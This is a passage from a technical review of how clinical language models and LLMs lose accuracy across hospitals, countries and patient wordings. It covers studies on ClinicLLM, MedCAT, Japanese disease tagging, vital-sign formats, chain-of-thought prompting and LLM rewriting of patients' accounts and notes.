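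A third analysis sorted the notes into four clusters by content. Patients' age, their number of other illnesses and the length of the note best distinguished the clusters, and Rahman and colleagues list these among the factors that affect generalisation. But the analysis predicted which cluster a note belonged to, not whether ClinicLLM's prediction for that note was correct. The clusters were also spread fairly evenly across the hospitals, so they don't explain Hospital 4's results. Note length could still matter because the model accepts at most 512 tokens and would lose part of a longer note.

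Fine-tuning on a hospital's own notes was the most useful remedy. The paper reports gains of 0.25% to 11.74%, but these are relative changes and leave out Hospital 1, whose score fell by 0.007. Scores rose by 0.002 at Hospital 2, 0.017 at Hospital 3 and 0.06 at Hospital 4. Hospital 4's score after fine-tuning was 0.572, which is still too low to be of much use.

Local training helped calibration more, meaning the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The average mismatch fell from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3 and from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4. Calibration matters when a hospital acts on a fixed risk threshold.

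For the two small hospitals, the researchers also tried adding similar notes from elsewhere to the training data. This raised the AUROC at Hospital 4 from 0.709 to 0.748 on the random test, but made performance slightly worse at both hospitals on later patients. A team that used only the random test would have chosen this method. The selection of similar notes was also broad, bringing each training set to more than 100,000 notes, about two thirds of the full collection.

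### A concept tagger at three London trusts

In *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT*, Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues (2020) moved a MedCAT model to organisations that were not involved in its original training. MedCAT finds mentions of medical concepts in notes and links each one to a code, which in this study came from SNOMED CT. It starts with a dictionary of names for each concept. When a name is ambiguous, such as "hr" for hour or heart rate, it compares the surrounding words with contexts it has learned.

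MedCAT can learn those contexts without human labels by finding names that have only one meaning, such as "chronic obstructive airway disease", and recording the words around them. It also learns from clinicians, who check its tags and correct them.

The developers trained the model on 17 million documents from King's College Hospital and then on annotations by clinicians there. They sent it to University College London Hospitals (UCLH) and to South London and Maudsley (SLaM), a mental health trust. Each trust kept its own notes and tested the model on them. The comparison covered 14 groups of concepts, including diabetes, heart failure, stroke and chest pain, and the table gives the average F1 across them.

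| Training, each row adding to the one above | King's | UCLH | SLaM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary only | 0.638 | | |
| US intensive-care notes, no labels | 0.840 | | |
| King's notes, no labels | 0.889 | | |
| 3,358 annotations from King's | 0.947 | 0.903 | 0.885 |
| The receiving trust's notes, no labels | | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| The receiving trust's annotations | | 0.926 | 0.945 |

Before local training, the model from King's had an F1 score 0.044 lower at UCLH and 0.062 lower at SLaM than at King's. Local training reduced those gaps to 0.021 and 0.002. It used 499 annotations at UCLH, about a seventh of the number used at King's, and 1,425 at SLaM, a little under half the King's number.

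Some concepts had larger losses than the averages show. The standard deviation across concept groups was 0.044 at King's but 0.103 at UCLH when the model was first used there, so the model must have scored well below 0.903 on a few groups. Training on unlabelled local notes hardly changed the average at UCLH but raised it by 0.022 at SLaM. That makes sense if SLaM's psychiatric notes differ more from King's notes than those of UCLH, another general hospital, because the model would have more new contexts to learn.

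The 0.002 gap at SLaM is less exact than it looks, because the three test sets differed. SLaM's notes contained no examples of three of the 14 groups (breathlessness, chest pain and pulmonary embolism). Pairs of annotators labelled the SLaM notes, and the researchers discarded any mention on which a pair disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. At UCLH, an experienced clinician settled disagreements instead. King's had no double annotation. The paper's abstract reports an F1 above 0.94 between hospitals, but the F1 at UCLH was only 0.926.

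King's and SLaM labelled context differently, such as whether a patient has the condition mentioned. King's sorted mentions into affirmed, negated and hypothetical, while SLaM used "patient", "other" and "not applicable". Kraljevic and colleagues had to merge categories before they could compare the two. With the merged categories, a model trained first at King's and then at SLaM scored 0.08 higher on SLaM notes, in F1 averaged over categories, than one trained only at SLaM. Training at another hospital can therefore be a useful starting point, even when a model needs local adaptation.

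### Disease names in Japanese notes

MedCAT relies on a dictionary and fairly simple word statistics. LLMs are trained on far more varied text, so they might work better on unfamiliar notes. Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, where the task was to mark disease names in Japanese text.

The researchers trained their models on published case reports and tested them on 100 invented progress notes, using no hospital records despite the study's title. To produce the notes, ten physicians from different institutions each rewrote the same ten exam-style cases as they would write them at work. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, training on progress notes and testing on case reports.

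The researchers compared a Japanese version of Llama 3.1, an LLM with 8 billion parameters, with a Japanese version of BERT, a much smaller masked language model, which learns by guessing words hidden in a text. They fine-tuned both models and gave GPT-4o only instructions and one annotated example.

| Model | Case reports to case reports | Case reports to progress notes | Progress notes to progress notes | Progress notes to case reports |
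|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.737 | 0.598 | 0.797 | 0.555 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 0.784 | 0.698 | 0.819 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.534 | 0.499 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

Moving the models from case reports to progress notes lowered F1 by 13.9 points for BERT and 8.6 for Llama. The reverse move lowered it by 24.2 and 14.7 points. GPT-4o lost the least but also scored the lowest in every column, so a small loss alone is a poor measure of quality.

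Llama did better than BERT on the progress notes because its precision was higher (0.708 against 0.518). BERT wrongly marked "tumour markers" and "platelets" as diseases, and sometimes marked only part of a disease's name. Llama's recall was slightly lower than BERT's (0.689 against 0.707), so there is no sign that it recognised more of the physicians' terms.

Because every physician wrote up the same cases, Shimizu and colleagues could compare the effect of the writer with that of the disease. Llama's scores varied little from one physician to another, while BERT did badly on some physicians' notes. Both models' scores varied more between cases than between physicians, and Llama's also dropped sharply on some cases. The medical content of the notes therefore seems to have affected Llama's scores more than the style did, although ten physicians and ten cases are a small sample.

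The study is evidence that one fine-tuned LLM, Llama, lost less accuracy than one smaller model, BERT, when the type of document changed. It didn't measure how much accuracy either would lose between two real hospitals, where templates, copied text and local abbreviations also differ. It also doesn't show why Llama lost less, because the models differed in size, pretraining and method. Llama rewrote each sentence with tags around the diseases, while BERT labelled each token. The researchers left out models pretrained on Japanese medical text, which might have narrowed the gap.

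Two other studies had similar results. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (2024), a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters beat BERT by one to three points in F1 on the three collections used for training. On a fourth collection, which neither model had trained on, it won by five points (0.846 against 0.798). *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and both scored above 0.92 on adult intensive-care notes. It concludes that model size matters when the notes change to neonatal ones, although its neonatal test was very small. If that conclusion is right, two models that score equally on familiar notes can differ in accuracy on new kinds of notes.

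### Moves between countries

The largest losses appear in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (2026). Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues fine-tuned four medical language models on public US notes to mark problems, tests and treatments, and tested them on notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital. They then fine-tuned the same models on 120 of the hospital's notes and tested them on 60 others.

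| Model | Trained and tested on US notes | Trained on US notes, tested on Pakistani notes | Trained and tested on Pakistani notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Models trained on US notes lost 15 to 26 F1 points on Pakistani notes, and a small amount of local training recovered most of the loss. Models trained on Pakistani notes also did badly on US notes, with F1 scores from 0.42 to 0.62, so the problem was a mismatch between the two collections, not simply that the Pakistani notes were harder.

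GPT-3.5, which had no training on either set, did better on the Pakistani notes (0.91) than on the US ones (0.77). Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that its broader training made it more robust. But the comparison with the other models is doubtful, because the researchers probably calculated GPT-3.5's scores differently. Its recall and accuracy are identical in all four of its tests, which happens when recall is averaged over all labels in proportion to their frequency. The other models' recall and accuracy don't match in this way.

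In other studies the loss was small. Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral-24B to identify other illnesses in the German records of sleep-clinic patients in Bern. They then applied it, without further adaptation, to 250 English discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, and the average F1 across conditions fell only from 0.92 to 0.88. This is a good result, given that the language, country and type of note all changed. But the two scores were measured against different kinds of labels. Physicians had labelled the Bern records, while the US labels came from billing codes, which can omit a condition that the note mentions. The US test also covered only broad categories, such as diabetes and high blood pressure, which most notes name in plain terms.

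The size of a loss can also depend on how researchers measure it. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) tested a model that writes reports on EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. When the model had trained at another site, the overlap between its words and those of the local reports fell from 0.557 to 0.359. A score based on similarity of meaning fell only from 0.870 to 0.802. The paper concludes that the model kept much of the content but lost the site's reporting conventions. That is plausible, but meaning scores tend to be high even for texts with little in common, so the smaller drop could still reflect some serious errors.

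### Why a gap between hospitals is not proof of a language effect

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 LLMs on 380 notes from two US institutions, asking whether each patient had each of 29 conditions. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, at 0.725, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.722 and GPT-4o scored 0.707. All three models date from 2024, so current models may do better.

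These results pool the two institutions. In a further analysis of the open-weights models (those a hospital can download and run itself), the institution made no significant difference to precision. But even separate scores for each institution would be hard to interpret, because almost everything else differed too:

- The 180 notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were admission notes, and the 200 from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston were discharge notes.
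- The median length was 1,043 words at the NIH and 1,553 in Boston.
- A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a radiology resident labelled the Boston ones, with no overlap to check whether they agreed.
- The Boston notes come from a public research database, so some of the models may have seen them in training.
- Solid tumours without metastasis were present in 39% of NIH patients and 16% of Boston patients, while deficiency anaemia was present in 8% and 41%.

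Differences in disease rates alone can produce a large gap in F1. Suppose a model detects 70% of patients with deficiency anaemia at both institutions and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. With the disease rates above, its precision would be 0.54 at the NIH and 0.91 in Boston, and its F1 would be 0.61 and 0.79. This 18-point gap would occur with no difference in how accurately the model interprets the notes, and it is larger than either model's drop between case reports and progress notes in the main Japanese test.

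The mix of conditions also affects a model's average score. In Mukherjee and colleagues' benchmark, the GPT and Claude models had an F1 of about 0.93 for high blood pressure and about 0.77 for drug abuse. A model would get a lower overall score at a hospital where the harder conditions were more common.

Differences in labelling rules can produce an even more misleading gap. *SHIELD* tested its models for removing identifying details on another collection, and every model scored close to zero on patients' ages because the two collections defined the "age" label differently. The same problem may account for part of the loss in Pakistan, where a local team labelled the hospital's notes and other annotators had labelled the US ones. Fine-tuning on local notes teaches a model the local labelling rules as well as the local language, so a recovery after fine-tuning doesn't prove that language caused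 the loss.

Some losses come from local vocabulary. In one of the *SHIELD* tests on outside notes, the best model scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on dates, ID numbers and phone numbers but 0.02 on hospital names. Hospital names vary by region much more than the formats of dates and phone numbers do.

A few checks can narrow down the cause of a gap. Comparing patients of similar age and illness reduces the effect of patient mix, and having one team label samples from both hospitals shows how much the labelling rules matter. Testing a model trained on neither set can show whether one set is harder. Given no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.508 on all the Japanese case reports and 0.477 on all the progress notes, so harder progress notes may account for a few points of the loss there. Isolating the effect of wording requires an experiment that keeps the medical facts the same.

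### Adapting a model when notes cannot leave the hospital

A hospital can improve a model without knowing exactly why it lost accuracy. Privacy rules often prevent the hospital from sending notes to the developer, but several methods don't require sharing them.

The simplest option is to run an open-weights LLM on the hospital's own computers and change only its instructions, for example by adding a list of local abbreviations. Mukherjee and colleagues ran most of their open-weights models on the NIH's computing cluster, and the best of them matched the commercial models. Changing the instructions requires no training, but the hospital still has to label some notes to check whether the new instructions helped.

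If instructions aren't enough, hospitals can share a trained model without sharing their notes, as in the MedCAT project. The receiving hospital can train the model first on its own unlabelled notes, which takes computing time but little of clinicians' time, and then on a few hundred local annotations. The results at UCLH and SLaM suggest that training on unlabelled notes is most worthwhile when the new notes are very different from the old ones. Record systems already store some outcomes, such as readmission, so nobody has to label the notes by hand. Hospital 4 had 3,451 notes labelled this way for ClinicLLM, although the resulting model was still poor.

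Fine-tuning small models takes little computing power. Hasheminasab and colleagues needed about an hour and a half on a single graphics processor to fine-tune each model to mark concepts in local notes. They rented the processor through Google's cloud service, so their de-identified notes left the hospital's own machines. A hospital that doesn't allow this would have to buy or borrow the hardware.

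Sharing a trained model can also reveal information about the patients in its training notes. Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, confirmed that models trained directly on patients' records are vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. They propose training a "teacher" model on the private records and sharing only a "student" that learns from the teacher's output. If the student's training text contains no private notes, the student can reveal much less about patients. But its accuracy depends on that text being reasonably similar to real notes, and it can learn the teacher's mistakes.

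Hospitals can also train one model together by exchanging updates to its weights while each keeps its own notes, a method called federated learning. None of the studies above tested it. It would train the model on more varied notes, but the model could still perform poorly at a small hospital, as ClinicLLM did when trained on pooled notes from all four hospitals.

Hospitals can also adapt a model using invented notes, which contain no patient data and can be sent anywhere. Llama 3.1 scored 0.819 on the Japanese progress notes after training on other notes from the same invented set, compared with 0.698 after training on case reports. The true gain is probably smaller, because the training and test notes described the same ten cases and came from the same ten physicians. Physicians may also write more carefully when inventing notes for a study than at the end of a shift, so a hospital would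 still have to test the adapted model on its real notes.

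## The same facts in different words: controlled experiments

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by writing the same case in two ways and giving both versions to the same model. Both versions have the same correct answer, so if the model gets only one right, the difference cannot be due to sicker patients or a different annotator.

### How the comparison works

Researchers start with cases whose correct answers are known, rewrite each one, check that the clinical facts are unchanged, and run the same model on both versions. The basic result is the difference in accuracy, but the pairs also show how many answers changed between right and wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases in two wordings and gets 150 of them right only in the first wording and 60 right only in the second. Its accuracy falls by 9 points, but 210 answers changed between right and wrong. McNemar's test, the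 usual one for such pairs, uses only those 210 cases to calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be by chance.

Early experiments used a program to make small edits to the text. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, introduced typos, abbreviations, synonyms and other changes into the test examples for three small models, all pretrained on the MIMIC-III notes from Boston. The best, ClinicalXLNet, was 85.1% accurate at judging whether one sentence followed from another. With at most one edit per example, its accuracy fell to 77.6% when the program abbreviated a phrase and to 79.0% when it spelled out an abbreviation.

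The second drop is surprising because spelling out an abbreviation should make a sentence clearer. The program took its expansions from a list and may have picked wrong ones, which could explain the drop. The researchers checked by hand only the types of edit they thought likely to change the meaning, which did not include expanding abbreviations. Their synonyms were also loose. In one example, "tolerate procedure" became "tolerate therapy".

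LLMs can now retell a whole case, which sounds more natural but makes the facts harder to control. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to write 3,600 sets of symptoms at three levels of "noise". In one set, the plain version describes sensitive skin and dented nails. The noisier version adds a memory of a bad sunburn at the beach, which a doctor assessing the skin might well consider relevant. If a model changed its answer, the cause could be the rambling style or the sunburn.

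### Exam cases in patients' words

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, took more care over this problem. They chose 1,000 cases from MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and had an LLM (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice is a doctor writing up the case, the socioeconomic voice is a patient worried about money and work, and the cultural voice is a patient who talks about family, tradition and the body in metaphors. A separate LLM call checked that each retelling kept every original fact, and the generator reran if one was missing. Three physicians then reviewed 300 retellings and found no fact missing or altered.

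Twelve open-weights models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered the four-option multiple-choice questions. Their mean accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. The pooled loss was 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), or about 26% more wrong answers. Every model did worse in both patient voices, and the gap between the clinical voice and a model's worse patient voice ranged from 7 to 16 points.

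Larger models were more accurate overall, but Singh and colleagues found no evidence that they lost less accuracy. They tested only 12 models, so they could have missed a modest difference. MedGemma 4B had the second-largest loss despite being tuned for medicine.

These models performed better with jargon and worse with everyday language. This agrees with *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, where a model found fewer decisions as the text became more like ordinary prose. The effect matters most for software that reads patients' messages or consultation transcripts, and less for software that reads only doctors' notes.

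### Phantoms, spirits and dementia

One of the cases is a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become rude to customers, muddles his accounts and struggles to find words. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a frontotemporal dementia. The clinical version states that he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models answered correctly. In the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, in which visual hallucinations are typical. (The twelfth model is missing from these counts because it often failed to follow instructions.)

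The appendix to Singh and colleagues' paper casts doubt on their conclusion that the models read the metaphor as a symptom. In the socioeconomic version, the man says plainly that he isn't seeing things, and the generator also appended the whole original question, which states that he has no hallucinations. Even so, 8 of 11 models again chose Lewy body dementia.

The clinical retelling may also have made the question easier. In the original question, the man "sometimes behaves very rudely to the customers" and has trouble managing his finances. The retelling changes this to "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", textbook terms for frontotemporal dementia that already do part of the diagnosis. Singh and colleagues measure the 9.6-point loss against the clinical retelling, not the original question, so if such rewording was common, some of the loss came from clues in the clinical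 voice rather than harm from the patient voices.

### Checks on length, added details and age

The patient retellings differed from the clinical ones in more than tone. They averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical voice. Most added at least one detail that could affect the diagnosis or treatment, such as a home remedy, and about half didn't give the patient's age in figures. Singh and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the loss:

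- **Length.** The loss was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the retellings and 9.8 for the longer half.
- **Added details.** In the 344 questions where neither patient version added more than one relevant detail, the loss was 9.4 points.
- **Age.** In the 299 questions where both patient versions gave the age in figures, the loss was 8.5 points, so missing ages explain a small part of it.
- **Age and added details together.** Only 106 questions met both conditions. The loss there was 6.5 points, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 10.5.
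- **Missing facts.** In 84 socioeconomic retellings, the generator had pasted in the full original question, as it did for the shopkeeper. The loss was still 6.8 points, although no original fact could be missing.

These checks make it unlikely that length or lost facts account for most of the effect, but they can't rule out an effect from how the retellings were made. Singh and colleagues generated the clinical voice at a temperature of 0.25 and the patient voices at 0.90, and a higher temperature makes the generator's choice of words more random. The clinical version is also in the third person, while the patient versions are in the first. Singh and colleagues did not produce a neutral retelling at the higher temperature, which would have separated the effect of voice from that of randomness, so they claim only that the models are sensitive to these particular retellings.

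The test was also multiple-choice, so it didn't require models to generate follow-up questions or express uncertainty. It included no frontier models, and a flat trend between 3 and 24 billion parameters is weak evidence about models many times larger.

### Typos, tone and drug names

Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, *The Medium is the Message*, in which smaller changes (typos, colourful language and cues about gender) altered LLMs' triage recommendations. Triage is the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where. A changed recommendation shows that the model is inconsistent, but showing that it became less accurate requires someone to decide which recommendation was right.

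Clinicians may be inconsistent too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compares treatment decisions by LLMs and clinicians when the gender, style or format of a case changes. It also warns that some rewordings may hide or play down clinical information. If a clinician and a model both change their decisions after such a rewording, the reason may be that the text became less informative.

Drug names allow a cleaner test because a brand name and a generic name can refer to the same medicine. Gallifant and colleagues (2024) swapped one for the other in biomedical test questions, and described language models in their title as "surprisingly fragile" to drug names. The models they tested are now old, but the names staff use still vary between hospitals. Generic names can also differ by country, as with paracetamol in Britain and acetaminophen in the United States.

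A model could depend on a drug's name because many generic names contain a stem that marks the class of drug, such as "-pril" in lisinopril and ramipril, which lower blood pressure. Brand names usually lack the stem, so a model that relied on it would lose a clue when a brand name replaced the generic one. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines how LLMs use the form of a drug's name as a shortcut. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that LLMs rely too heavily on the names of Chinese medicines when they identify the ingredients. A model that relied on names in these ways would do well on drugs with informative names and badly on the rest, and a test set with mostly informative names would hide the problem.

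### Vital signs in three formats

Numbers are easier to keep constant across different wordings than narrative details. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) took the vital signs of 200 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, such as temperature, heart rate and blood pressure, and wrote each patient's measurements in three formats. The first was a structured list with a named field for every value. The second put the values into one fixed sentence with full names and units. The third used phrasing from a collection of patient notes, replacing the original numbers with the MIMIC-IV patient's measurements.

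A program, not annotators, calculated the correct answers. Seventeen LLMs answered questions that required finding a value, doing a calculation, finding when a value was highest or first crossed a threshold, or counting how often something happened. (The paper reports 1,624 questions, but the entries in its table add up to 1,424.) The newest model was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded. Its accuracy was as follows.

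| Task | Structured list | Fixed sentence | Note-style text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Calculate | 97.3% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Compare values over time | 86.7% | 84.8% | 72.2% |
| Count events | 78.6% | 79.6% | 62.2% |

Turning the list into sentences made almost no difference to GPT-5's accuracy, but the note-style text lowered it by 14 points on comparisons and 16 on counting. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, lost 12 and 11 points on the same tasks, yet scored higher than GPT-5 on both in every format. This odd result may mean that some of GPT-5's errors came from how it formatted its answers, since the scoring required an exact match.

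The note-style text was also much longer, averaging 1,480 tokens compared with 551 for the fixed sentences. Comparing and counting require a model to go through all the measurements, so length could explain part of the loss on those two tasks. When the researchers checked 100 converted samples by hand, 96 were correct, so a drop of one or two points in finding values may be due to conversion errors rather than the model.

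In a follow-up experiment that avoids most of these problems, Nguyen and colleagues reused the fixed sentence and changed one feature at a time for the counting task. Missing units and abbreviated labels such as "HR" and "RR" caused most of the errors, and accuracy fell further when the two were combined. Changing the order of the measurements or the punctuation between them had almost no effect.

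This makes sense because a label and a unit both help identify a number. "O2 saturation 98%" is clear even if the label or the unit is missing or unfamiliar. The number 98 alone could be an oxygen saturation, a heart rate or a temperature in Fahrenheit.

Nguyen and colleagues advise clinicians to write units, including next to abbreviations. Hospitals may find it easier to bypass the notes, since the EHR usually stores vital signs in separate fields. A program can count and compare those values without an LLM, although it would miss measurements that staff recorded only in the notes.

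### Invented wording and real notes

A controlled test can show that a model is sensitive to a change in wording, but not how often that change occurs at a particular hospital. If a model loses accuracy only on notes with some feature, then

overall loss = share of notes with the feature × loss on those notes

For example, a model that loses 12 points when units are missing would lose 3.6 points overall at a hospital where 30% of notes leave them out, and 0.6 points where 5% do. A hospital can measure the share of notes without units with a text search, without labelling any notes. The estimate will be wrong if the feature tends to occur with others, as missing units probably do with abbreviations.

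An experiment's result will also be wrong if the invented wording doesn't resemble real wording. A single LLM wrote all of Singh and colleagues' patient voices. One of them, a shopkeeper, compares forgotten words to shy birds in a thicket, which sounds more like a novel than like a patient talking. On a scale from 1 to 5, physicians rated the realism of the clinical voice at 4.89, the socioeconomic voice at 4.64 and the cultural voice at 4.19, but they agreed poorly with each other. No patients or members of the communities concerned reviewed the text.

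Nguyen and colleagues drew their third format, which they call realistic, from a collection of exam questions, published case reports and texts written for search competitions. Its phrasing varies more than a fixed template's but may not resemble that of notes written on a busy ward. The invented Japanese progress notes were probably closer to real ones because physicians wrote them, but writing notes this way is slow.

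Controlled tests are therefore most useful for finding weaknesses. If a test shows that a model confuses values written without units, the team using it knows to look for such values in its own notes. A good result is less informative because the hospital may have documentation habits that the test didn't cover.

### Reasoning step by step

The simplest remedies change only the instructions. Singh and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), told them to ignore how the patient speaks, and tried both instructions together. In two further methods, the model first converted the patient's account into either a prose clinical vignette or a form with fixed fields, then answered from that version without seeing the original. The table gives average accuracy for the 11 models that could carry out all of these steps.

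| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Both instructions | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a vignette, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fill in a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in every voice but didn't significantly narrow the gap in any of the 11 models. Telling the models to ignore the patient's style narrowed the gap slightly, but only by lowering accuracy in the clinical voice.

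Step-by-step reasoning can even lower scores when models extract information from real clinical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared it with answering directly on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o's score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and weaker models tended to lose more.

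The two studies' results probably differ because their tasks do. Several models tested in both studies gained from step-by-step reasoning on the exam cases and lost on the clinical tasks. For Mistral Small 24B, accuracy on the exam cases rose by 2.9 to 4.4 points, depending on the voice, but the average score on Wu and colleagues' tasks fell by 5.9. However, Llama 3.1 8B also gained slightly on the clinical tasks, and Ministral 8B lost on both. Exam questions supply the facts and require an inference from them, while many of the clinical tasks require the model to copy or label exactly what a note contains. Each extra reasoning step on those tasks is another chance to drop or alter something.

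Wu and colleagues' further analyses support this explanation. The loss grew as the reasoning got longer and shrank when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the note. Numbers and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelets) and "pft" (pulmonary function test) were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. An expert reviewer also found cases where the model had treated a past illness as a current one. These are associations, so notes full of numbers and abbreviations may simply be harder. Some of the loss may also come from answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read, which has little to do with understanding.

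The study measured total scores and did not present the same facts in different words, so it can't show whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model more or less sensitive to wording. A hospital that wants to extract facts from notes should still compare step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on its own task, because a gain on exam questions may not carry over.

### Rewriting the patient's account first

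Rewriting the account as a clinical vignette cut the gap by about half, from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and raised accuracy in the patient voices by 3.9 points. The gap shrank significantly in 8 of the 11 models. For example, rewriting the shopkeeper's account raised the number of models that gave the right diagnosis from 2 to 8 for the cultural version and from 2 to 5 for the socioeconomic version.

But accuracy in the patients' voices was 58.6% with both rewriting and step-by-step reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning was more accurate in the clinical voice. The gap between the voices is smaller after rewriting because rewriting did not improve accuracy in the clinical voice. On this evidence, a hospital that wants correct answers for its patients would have little reason to prefer either method, unless it also wanted the same patient to get the same answer however they described their illness.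 Singh and colleagues suggest combining the methods but did not test the combination.

Part of the benefit came from a change in the question sentence rather than from rewriting the symptoms. After the rewrite, the model received the exam's original question sentence, while under direct prompting it often had only the patient's version of it. In the 207 cases where both patient versions already contained the original sentence, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 in the others.

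The form with fixed fields reduced the gap by a similar amount, but accuracy fell in every voice. An LLM judge estimated that the form kept 72 to 80% of the facts, while the prose rewrite kept 81 to 96%. The form had no field for home remedies or exposures, and its instructions had the model leave out home remedies, so a more complete form might do better.

Rewriting also added facts the patient had not given. Of the rewrites of patients' accounts, 34% gave a numerical age that was not in the account, and half of these ages were wrong by eight years or more. The models also added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose in 29% of rewrites of the socioeconomic voice and 19% of rewrites of the cultural voice. They were apparently filling in what a clinical vignette usually contains, such as "no known drug allergies". Each relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage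 point.

An invented allergy status is more dangerous in a hospital than in an exam, because someone may prescribe a drug based on it. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and restricting the rewrite to values that are in the source. Software can partly enforce this restriction by rejecting any number that doesn't appear in the original, although it would need to recognise numbers written as words.

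Some models can't use this method. OpenBioLLM 8B, another medical model, rarely produced a usable rewrite, and its accuracy fell from about 47% to 10%, so the averages above exclude it.

### Standardising whole notes

A hospital could do the same with its clinicians' notes, turning local shorthand into standard language before another model processes them. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, GPT-4 expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations, corrected 3.3 spelling errors and replaced 3.1 non-standard terms per note. It also sorted the text under fixed headings. All the notes came from one neurology clinic.

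Reviewers compared 20 of the notes with the originals in detail and found no lost content. With so small a sample, the true share of notes that lose something could still be as high as about 14%. Completeness also had the lowest average rating of the five qualities, 4.04 out of 5, which suggests some caution.

The instructions included an example that expanded "MS" as multiple sclerosis. That suits a clinic where most patients have the disease, but it would be a bad example in cardiology. GPT-4 also changed "feeling blue" to "symptoms of depression", which is closer to a diagnosis than a description of mood. The study didn't test whether another model read the standardised notes more accurately, so that benefit is still an assumption.

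Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, looked more closely at what rephrasing omits and adds. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rephrased the MIMIC notes, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words. A program then listed the medical concepts in a sample of notes before and after rephrasing. Among the ten types of concept that each model most often added or omitted, Llama 3.1 added 9,321 concepts and omitted 8,979, Mistral added 7,409 and omitted 4,238, and Qwen added 5,641 and omitted 5,288.

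These counts are rough because the program finds concepts by matching strings and makes mistakes. "Gene or genome" was among the concept types most often omitted, which is strange for hospital notes. The program may have mistaken clinical abbreviations for gene names, in which case spelling out an abbreviation would count as an omission.

A more careful check covered 25 notes. An LLM split the original and rephrased versions of each note into single facts and judged whether the other version supported each one. The original notes supported 90% of the facts in Llama's versions and 97% of those in Mistral's (precision). Llama's versions kept 59% of the original facts, and Mistral's kept 81% (recall). The method of rephrasing also matters, as the five longest notes show.

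| Model | Whole note: precision | Whole note: recall | In chunks: precision | In chunks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Processing notes in chunks preserved many more facts but also produced more false ones, because a model that sees only part of a note may guess at the rest. The models described one patient as a non-smoker although the note mentioned tobacco use, and another as having been given iron supplements when the patient had only had a blood test for iron. They also had trouble with shorthand, sometimes mistaking a blood pressure for a breathing rate. If a standardising step misreads the abbreviations it is supposed to clarify, the next reader is less likely to notice the mistake because it is now written in fluent English.

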